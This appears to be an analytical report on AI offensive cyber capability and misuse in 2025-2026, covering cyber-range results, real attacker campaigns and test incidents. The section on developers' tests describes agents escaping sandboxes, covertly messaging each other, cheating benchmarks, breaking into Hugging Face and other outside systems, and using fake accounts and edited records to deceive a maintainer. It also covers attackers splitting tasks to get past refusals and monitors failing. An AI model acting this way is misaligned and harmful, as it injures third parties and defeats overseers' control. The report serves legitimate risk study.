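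Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told a US congressional subcommittee in June that there had been no sudden jump in capability. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) cited researchers' forecast from early 2025 that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of that year, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. He also listed earlier discoveries, including 15 zero-days that a Berkeley team found with AI in spring 2025 and about 20 that Google's Big Sleep agent found that summer.

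The Forum represents companies that build these models, but the bigger weakness is that Meserole's evidence concerns coding and discovery. It doesn't show how well a model writes exploits, which is where Epoch AI found the clearest jump. A modest gain near the top of a scale can also be a large drop in the failure rate. A model that improves from 80% to 93% fails 7 tasks in 100 instead of 20.

Meserole and Epoch AI can therefore both be largely right. Models had been getting steadily better at coding and at finding flaws, and in spring 2026 they reached the point where they could often turn a flaw into a working exploit. Steady improvement can produce such a sudden change because an exploit needs several steps to work in a row. If an exploit has ten steps, raising the success rate of each step from 70% to 95% raises the success rate of the whole exploit from about 3% to about 60%.

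Meserole argued that nobody should have been surprised and that the same trends would continue. A fast trend should worry defenders almost as much as a sudden jump. In February, AISI estimated that the tasks models could handle were already becoming almost six times longer every year.

### Zero Energy

By autumn, AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

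Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted weak path for the model to find. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated machine for the most powerful accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software that looks for suspicious behaviour on each computer. The models started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research section without hints from AISI.

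AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which it had seen on its earlier ranges. A year before, Irregular had found most of these abilities missing, and models lost track of what they were doing in any large, unfamiliar network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere above about 76%, so the models were reliable as well as capable on this network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete,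 wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The result makes it less likely that Mythos Preview was an outlier, since a different company's models made another large advance within months. AISI has not yet reported how Anthropic's models do on Zero Energy, so the result does not place the two companies' models on the same trend line. The NCSC states its view in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

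Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company in several ways. Nobody watched the alerts, and no person or AI responded to the attack. AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well in the simulation. The computers also lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was small, and it had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations now rely on.

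A mistake in the setup also helped the models. AISI meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a router configuration error let them reach protected internal systems directly. The runs are therefore weak evidence about whether the models could have got through the outer layer as AISI designed it. The result is still meaningful, because real networks contain plenty of configuration errors.

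The test could also underestimate what the model can do. AISI notes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model might all improve the results. It didn't measure how much the model helps human attackers.

### Attacks on real software

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tests the model on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each of the 226 challenges gives the model a goal but no planted flaw to exploit, so it may have to find a zero-day. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

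| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The labels are Irregular's predictions of difficulty, and they did not match the results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium. The zero in the last row may reflect a real barrier, but since the labels were inaccurate for the other levels, they are not a precise guide to where it lies.

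GPT-6 Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely used database that would let an attacker run commands on the server over a network. It also found and exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

This is consistent with the Zero Energy result because the targets were different. AISI's network was hardened in the sense that it followed many good security practices, while Irregular's hardest challenges involve individual products whose makers have closed off most ways in. A company can configure its network carefully and still depend on software with undiscovered flaws. The difference matters because OpenAI defines its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability partly by whether a model can attack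 hardened targets, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating in November.

### Whether defenders would notice

A 15-hour attack gives defenders time to respond if they detect it, and Irregular's results suggest that models have improved least at evading detection. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. The sample is small, with only 22 short tasks in all.

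A model with mediocre stealth can still evade weak monitoring. AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems that had the same defences and detection as the originals. One basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the models' activity as a security event. An organization whose only protection is a product of that kind might not discover an attack until the attacker demands a ransom.

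An active defence can make AI attackers much less successful. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes a test in which an automated defender closed connections and changed security rules while AI attackers were at work. The attackers' success rate dropped to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. Alias Robotics develops this kind of software and so has an interest in reporting good results, but even by its own figures, attackers succeeded about half the time against some of the defended networks.

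Realistic tests like these have become harder to run. AISI used to give models internet access in some tests because an attacker's model would have it. After agents used that access in the summer to act against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that AISI added before resuming most of those tests. These precautions are sensible, but a model that can't freely search the web or download tools may do worse in a test than it would for a criminal.

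Capability tests also don't measure what attackers will choose to do. By early November, newly discovered flaws were clearly arriving in large numbers. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in October, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using familiar weaknesses, and many were running cheap open models instead of the ones that had just beaten AISI's hardest range (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

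## What attackers have done with AI so far

Nobody has a complete view of how attackers use AI. A developer such as Anthropic can read what a customer asked its model to do, while investigators who arrive after a break-in have only the files and logs that remain. Neither sees much of an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machine, so the best-documented cases may not be the most serious.

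### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organizations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

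The attackers connected Claude to ordinary security tools and split the campaign into small tasks that each looked legitimate. They told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude then scanned the targets, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials on other machines and sorted through the data it found. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from scanning to exploitation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

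Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work in this case is based on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which at times reached several per second. No person types that fast, so this is good evidence of automation, but it is a weaker basis for a percentage because the 10–20% that people did included most of the major decisions.

Claude also made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

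The known harm was stolen data. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that the model prepared tens of thousands of a victim's internal records for removal and that a person directed the final download. A well-resourced state group could probably have broken into these organizations without AI, given more people or more time. The case is therefore better evidence that AI saved labour than that it gave the group a new ability.

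### A criminal zero-day

The zero-day exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 may never have been used against a victim. Criminals were planning to attack many organizations at once through a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after the password, but only for someone who already had a valid login. Google told the tool's maintainers about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

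Google inferred from the criminals' script that they had used an AI model. The script had long explanatory notes, textbook formatting and an invented severity score, all typical of AI-written code. Google had high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, and it did not think the model was its own Gemini.

The script's style is strong evidence that a model wrote it but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also pointed to the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption about whom the program should trust. Fuzzers rarely catch such errors because the program doesn't crash, but a model can detect that the code contradicts its developer's intention. AI could plausibly have found the flaw, although experienced people find such flaws too.

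### Google's autumn reports

In September, Google described a campaign that collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that a suspected financially motivated attacker broke into an organization's cloud systems and used them as a base. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to set up AI agents. The agents scanned for weak systems, fixed their own errors and switched network addresses without an operator. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the six hours included planning and building the campaign as well as running it.

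Google's Mandiant investigators traced this campaign, so the evidence is more direct than in the May case. But the attacker first broke in before the agents started work, so AI explains only the speed and scale of what followed. The final harm is also unclear, because stolen credentials are mainly useful for further attacks.

At that point, Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline in use. Google Threat Intelligence Group changed that assessment in its 16 November report because of a system Google calls exploit_agent, which monitors widely used web software for patches. When a patch appears, AI agents compare the old and new code, work out what the patch fixes, write an exploit and launch it.

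Google based its attribution on Russian-language comments in the code and did not name a group or state, Otto reports. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Investigators also found scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to a machine, including one that removed rival attackers' tools.

Somebody still had to build exploit_agent and give it access to AI models, but individual attacks no longer needed a person. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that this was the first attacker her team had identified who automated finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organizations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described it more cautiously as a system set up to go from a published fix to "an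 attempted break-in". The difference between attempted and successful break-ins matters for judging harm, and Otto's account includes no count of victims.

In August, attackers targeted users of PaperCut, an Australian print management program. Information Age reports that they used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets, then attacked hundreds of organizations. By comparison, the espionage case Anthropic reported had about 30 targets.

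Automation also produces many failures. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Google found that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who had the DeepSeek model look for targets, find exploit tools and start attacks by itself. The impact Unit 42 could confirm came from the attacker's manual work.

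### Attacks in Switzerland, Italy and the UK

Government agencies began to report similar attacks in late November. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), the Swiss cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first attacks by AI agents. Four of the five attacks succeeded. Three of the five were against operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecommunications suppliers. Two of those three succeeded, but the agency reported no major disruption.

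Nobody knows who carried out the attacks, and the count is still unsettled. Two days before giving these figures, the agency had said that the agents succeeded in every case it knew of. All five reports arrived within a few days, some from small and medium-sized companies that came forward voluntarily. The timing could reflect a sudden wave of attacks, or victims recognizing earlier attacks once the subject was in the news.

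Italy's national incident response team reported larger campaigns. In cases it observed directly, AI agents broke into many systems within a few hours. In the UK, where the NCSC had seen the "marked rise" since September, some incidents took internet-facing services offline and others gave attackers access they could use later. The agents got in through old weaknesses such as default passwords, missing login checks and credentials that developers had left in shared code.

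The three agencies' reports support Google's claim that attackers now run AI agents against real organizations. The harm in these reports is mostly unauthorized access and some downtime, which is serious for a small company but far from a catastrophe.

### What banned users asked Claude to do

Individual cases tend to reach the public because they are unusual. Guru and colleagues studied a more ordinary group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move between machines inside a network. Most of these attackers used AI more to prepare attacks than to carry them out.

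The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

This is some evidence that misuse became more dangerous, since more of the later accounts asked for help with work inside a network. But the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the change. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and the score includes potential impact even if nobody was harmed. The median account used Claude for 16 attack techniques in both halves of the year.

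An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, which seems to support the argument that access to a model replaces expertise. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which draws on files that attackers had left behind, reached a different conclusion. It found that novices could make malicious programs but had limited success, while advanced users built far more capable ones.

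Both findings can be true, because the score mainly reflects what attackers requested and what could have followed, while Talos looked at what they managed to build. A novice can ask for the same dangerous thing as an expert but do much less with the answer. Talos also found that most attackers got models to comply without sophisticated tricks, so refusals probably don't explain why novices achieved less.

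### Counting reported cases

Daniel Miessler, who writes the security newsletter Unsupervised Learning, has tried to collect every published case. His ledger, *AI Hacking Incidents*, lists 289 attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 and grades the evidence that attackers used AI:

- **Confirmed (146 cases).** The model's developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as usage logs or recovered prompts.
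- **Strong (110 cases).** A credible security company or agency infers it from traces such as AI-written code. Google's May zero-day is this kind of evidence.
- **Suspected (33 cases).** AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

The ledger also separates cases where AI only assisted a person from cases where it carried out some or all of the attack itself.

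| Year | Reported cases | AI only assisted | AI did attack work | Share in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 | 45% |

Cases in which AI did attack work rose about sixfold in 2026 and accounted for most of the growth, while cases of assistance rose by less than half. This is probably the ledger's most useful finding, and it matches the change in Google's reports over the same period.

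The totals are much harder to interpret. The ledger includes a fake kidnapping call with a cloned voice and a romance scam with AI-generated pictures of Brad Pitt, and neither has much to do with exploiting software. It also counts a campaign against hundreds of organizations the same as one fraudulent phone call. For 201 of the cases, only one independent publisher reported the attack.

Miessler (2026) warns in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that his ledger includes only cases that people noticed and wrote up. He says he had been building it for only a few weeks when he announced it. A search in autumn 2026 probably finds recent cases more easily than those from 2023, which would exaggerate the growth.

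### Exploited zero-days

Google's counts of exploited flaws avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on whether anyone noticed that attackers used AI. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

August looks less like part of a steady climb when compared with the earlier months of 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives a monthly average of 11 for 2026, using data through August. If that average includes August, the other seven months averaged only about nine, slightly above the 2025 level. Annual counts have also been fairly flat. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

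August's high count is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If exploited zero-days were discovered independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 37 years. But the discoveries are not independent, because one attack can use several zero-days and one investigation can uncover a whole set. One high month is not yet a trend, but it is a reason to watch the next few months.

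The figures for all exploited flaws, including N-days, show a broader rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose from about 11 to about 18. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in those eight months, so their monthly rate roughly quadrupled.

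The number of newly disclosed flaws also rose, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Only 141 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, about one in 431, had been exploited. That small share makes the rise in disclosures less worrying, but it doesn't reduce the harm from the flaws that were exploited.

### How much of the rise AI caused

The number of attacks involving AI can rise even if the total number of attacks stays the same. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 attacks every year and use AI in 10% of them one year and 60% the next. The number of AI-enabled attacks grows from 100 to 600, but victims are no worse off unless AI also makes each attack more damaging. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, already assumes that every attacker uses AI in some way. If he is right, the number of attacks involving AI will soon be nearly the same as the total number of attacks.

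Reporting has also changed. Google now publishes regular reports on attackers' use of AI, Anthropic has a team that investigates misuse of Claude, and national agencies ask victims to come forward. More people are looking for signs of AI, so they would find more cases even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same. This affects Miessler's ledger most and Google's count of exploited flaws less, although better detection of exploitation would raise that count too.

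Defenders' searches for flaws can also lead to attacks. Markovic describes a case in which an AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more did so within a week. They stole data and installed malware. AI contributed to these attacks by finding the flaw, whether or not the attackers used AI themselves.

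It is hard to measure how often this happens, because public records of flaws have no standard label for those found by AI. Google identified some that AI probably found, and half of them let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes most of this difference to researchers, who tend to point their AI agents first at the most sensitive software, where flaws matter most to both defenders and attackers.

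Some of the victims in the NCSC's cases would have suffered a break-in eventually even without AI, because the attacks relied on old weaknesses. But an agent that can try thousands of organizations with little effort will also reach some that no person would have bothered to attack. The counts don't separate these additional victims from those who would have been attacked anyway.

The strongest case that AI has helped attackers concerns N-days, which are flaws that are already publicly known. Google suggests that most of the growth in exploitation came from these flaws, and thinks it "possible" that AI now makes it easier for attackers to turn patches and public announcements into exploits. Consistent with this, it reports that a North Korean group sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits, a volume of work that Google thinks would be impractical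 without AI. Anthropic's Firefox and Windows tests also showed that models can quickly turn known flaws into exploits.

AI therefore probably caused some of the rise in exploitation in 2026, but how much is unknown. The evidence that it raised total losses is weaker. Given the polls and ransomware figures that sceptics cite, AI is unlikely to have caused a big rise in everyday cybercrime so far.

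### Which models attackers used

These cases did not involve the models that caused the most alarm in 2026. Restricting Mythos Preview could not have prevented the espionage campaign, which took place seven months before Anthropic announced that model, or the activity of the 832 banned accounts, which used models that anyone could sign up for.

Some attackers use several models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one China-linked espionage group used a tool to switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex while writing exploits and phishing messages. exploit_agent could use both frontier models and models running on the attackers' own machines. An attacker with this kind of setup loses little when one company closes an account or one model refuses a request.

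Other attackers use small models. Google analysed PROMPTSPY, Android malware that describes the screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model from 2025, and follows its instructions about where to tap. Choosing where to tap requires very little of the skill that cyber ranges measure. A capability test can miss such misuse completely, because the model only has to do a simple task reliably inside someone else's program.

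Nobody has publicly named the model used in 170 of the 289 cases in the ledger. The cases with a named model are probably not representative, because developers such as Anthropic can search their own logs, while nobody keeps equivalent logs for a downloaded model. Google suspects that one China-linked group ran open-weight models inside its victims' cloud systems, where no AI company could see the prompts. If more attackers do this, developers' reports will cover a smaller share of attacks that involve AI.

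## Attacks that began in developers' own tests

In the summer of 2026, AI developers and one government institute disclosed attacks that, unlike those described so far, no person had intended. Their staff had given AI models a hacking exercise, and the models then attacked uninvolved organizations. Vetting customers and banning accounts could not have prevented this, because the users were the testers themselves. Some of the models had not been released, so restricting their release would not have helped either.

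### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 patched flaws, without giving them internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for help with the benchmark. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

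Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in these messages came from those 198. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. OpenAI let him and two other investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine the incident.

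Most of these agents already had the answers they needed. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the benchmark. But some had read that the public version of ExploitGym also checks whether a model used the intended flaw, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look like a real solution. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

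One agent stopped because it recognized that it should not harm real infrastructure, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the messages, described the activity as unethical and took no part.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose models were responsible, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI says its agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

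### Tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, then searched 481 million records of model activity and found no others as serious. In all four cases, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

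| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it realized they were real |
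| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to end its task |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in the three cases from July, Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Those cases are therefore weak evidence of unusual skill. The Hugging Face intrusion is much stronger evidence because OpenAI's agents found and combined previously unknown flaws.

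Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. Scientific American reports that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a flaw at another company. Google said its model had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems, according to a September NBC News report cited in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

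### AISI's July test

AISI had deliberately given its test agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but added that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

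Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI later replayed this attack in a simulation to find out what would have stopped it. A model working on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of information to it. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

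With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When the researchers let it continue instead, it attacked as often as before, including in all 25 trials with 16 additions. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 trials. Mythos 5 therefore usually obeyed an explicit ban, but it did not infer one from knowing that its target was real.

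Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises, measuring how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
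| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the newer models thought the exercise was ordinary.

GPT-6 Astra did worse than OpenAI's older models, but its result is hard to interpret too. In 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were made up, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it met or expected practical obstacles.

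Anthropic's own simulation, based on the malicious package incident, gave higher rates. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. Two similar simulations gave 1% and 30% for the same model, so neither number is a reliable estimate of what the model would do in a real test.

### Misaligned models or careless testing

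In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures. Claude kept describing its surroundings as simulated, which the company took as evidence of what the model believed. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the cases also showed misalignment, meaning that a model does not reliably act as its developers intend. It found that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when researchers showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the work that led up to it.

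AISI's replay supports this. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Ordinary mistakes would probably have supported the opposite conclusion some of the time. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they did not have the training data to check.

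California's attorney general blames OpenAI's conduct for the Hugging Face attack in a lawsuit reported on 17 November (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses OpenAI of withholding details of these incidents, so outsiders can't tell how many resembled the Hugging Face attack. The state still has to prove these allegations.

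OpenAI's own account supports part of the complaint. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message channel and agents getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

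AISI also had a warning. On 21 July it published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability tests, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. The unsanctioned actions in its own test began four days later. The finding was a reason to expect that a stuck model with internet access might look for a way around the rules, although cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger. AISI acknowledges that it did not reconsider internet access quickly enough as models improved, and Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising". Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but had in common that "they weren't being monitored".

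Careless testing and misalignment can also contribute to the same incident. Anthropic describes Claude's behaviour as reckless, meaning that it kept trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior". On this account, the model pursues its testers' goal in ways they would not have approved, and their mistakes make this possible. TechSpot reports that Anthropic now blames both a "failure of operational security" and models that are not "perfectly aligned".

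The evidence mostly favours this combined explanation. If poor security were the only cause, models in the same test should have behaved similarly. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, while the other six models did so in one of their 79 runs combined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the Mythos 5 figure. Mistakes in the instructions made some runs look impossible to solve within the rules, but AISI says the behaviour also occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed. The replay is further evidence against a simple misunderstanding, at least for Mythos 5.

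The test conditions also mattered. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and supporting software it uses in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The same models can therefore be fairly safe or dangerous depending on the setting the developer chooses.

There is much less evidence that the models had aims of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases. The closest thing to an exception was at OpenAI, where some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access for the group, though this activity grew out of attempts to pass the benchmark.

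Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so better instructions might have prevented the original attack. The unreleased Anthropic model stopped in the real incident but continued attacking in most of the reruns, so the incident makes its behavior look better than it usually was.

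Outsiders have had little chance to check these explanations. beSpacific's repost of METR's account says the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on one week of activity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That access matters because OpenAI found that complex cheating increased during a training run behind its research model, and that training then reinforced it. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its own training and did not find one.

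### Danger before release

A model can now harm outsiders before its developer has decided whether to release it. Developers and testers switch off safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities, so a capable model may be most dangerous during safety testing. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and has since tightened its testing.

The cases provide much less evidence about how released models behave in ordinary use. Testers had told the models to carry out a cyberattack, usually on a very hard target, and had removed protections that customers cannot remove. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The company considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to attack anything.

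Anthropic also found no intent to harm, and no attempt to hide evidence, in the four cases it first assessed. In AISI's test, however, Mythos 5 used fake identities and disguised what it had done. It did so to complete the task AISI had set, but that would not have reduced the harm to the maintainer if the deception had worked.

Some safeguards might also fail against this kind of behaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards, and they would have missed the malicious package because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Neither kind of monitor protects against a model that runs outside its developer's control, and OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

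## What evidence would show that a threshold has been crossed

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability. Anthropic's main safety policy sets no cyber threshold, even though the company's Mythos Preview model caused much of this year's alarm. Whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore depends on how its developer's policy is written as well as on what the model can do.

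### What each threshold requires

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (13 February 2026) has the fullest collection of these definitions. It reduces most of them to two conditions, significant help for non-experts and fully automated attacks, but the companies' wording differs a good deal.

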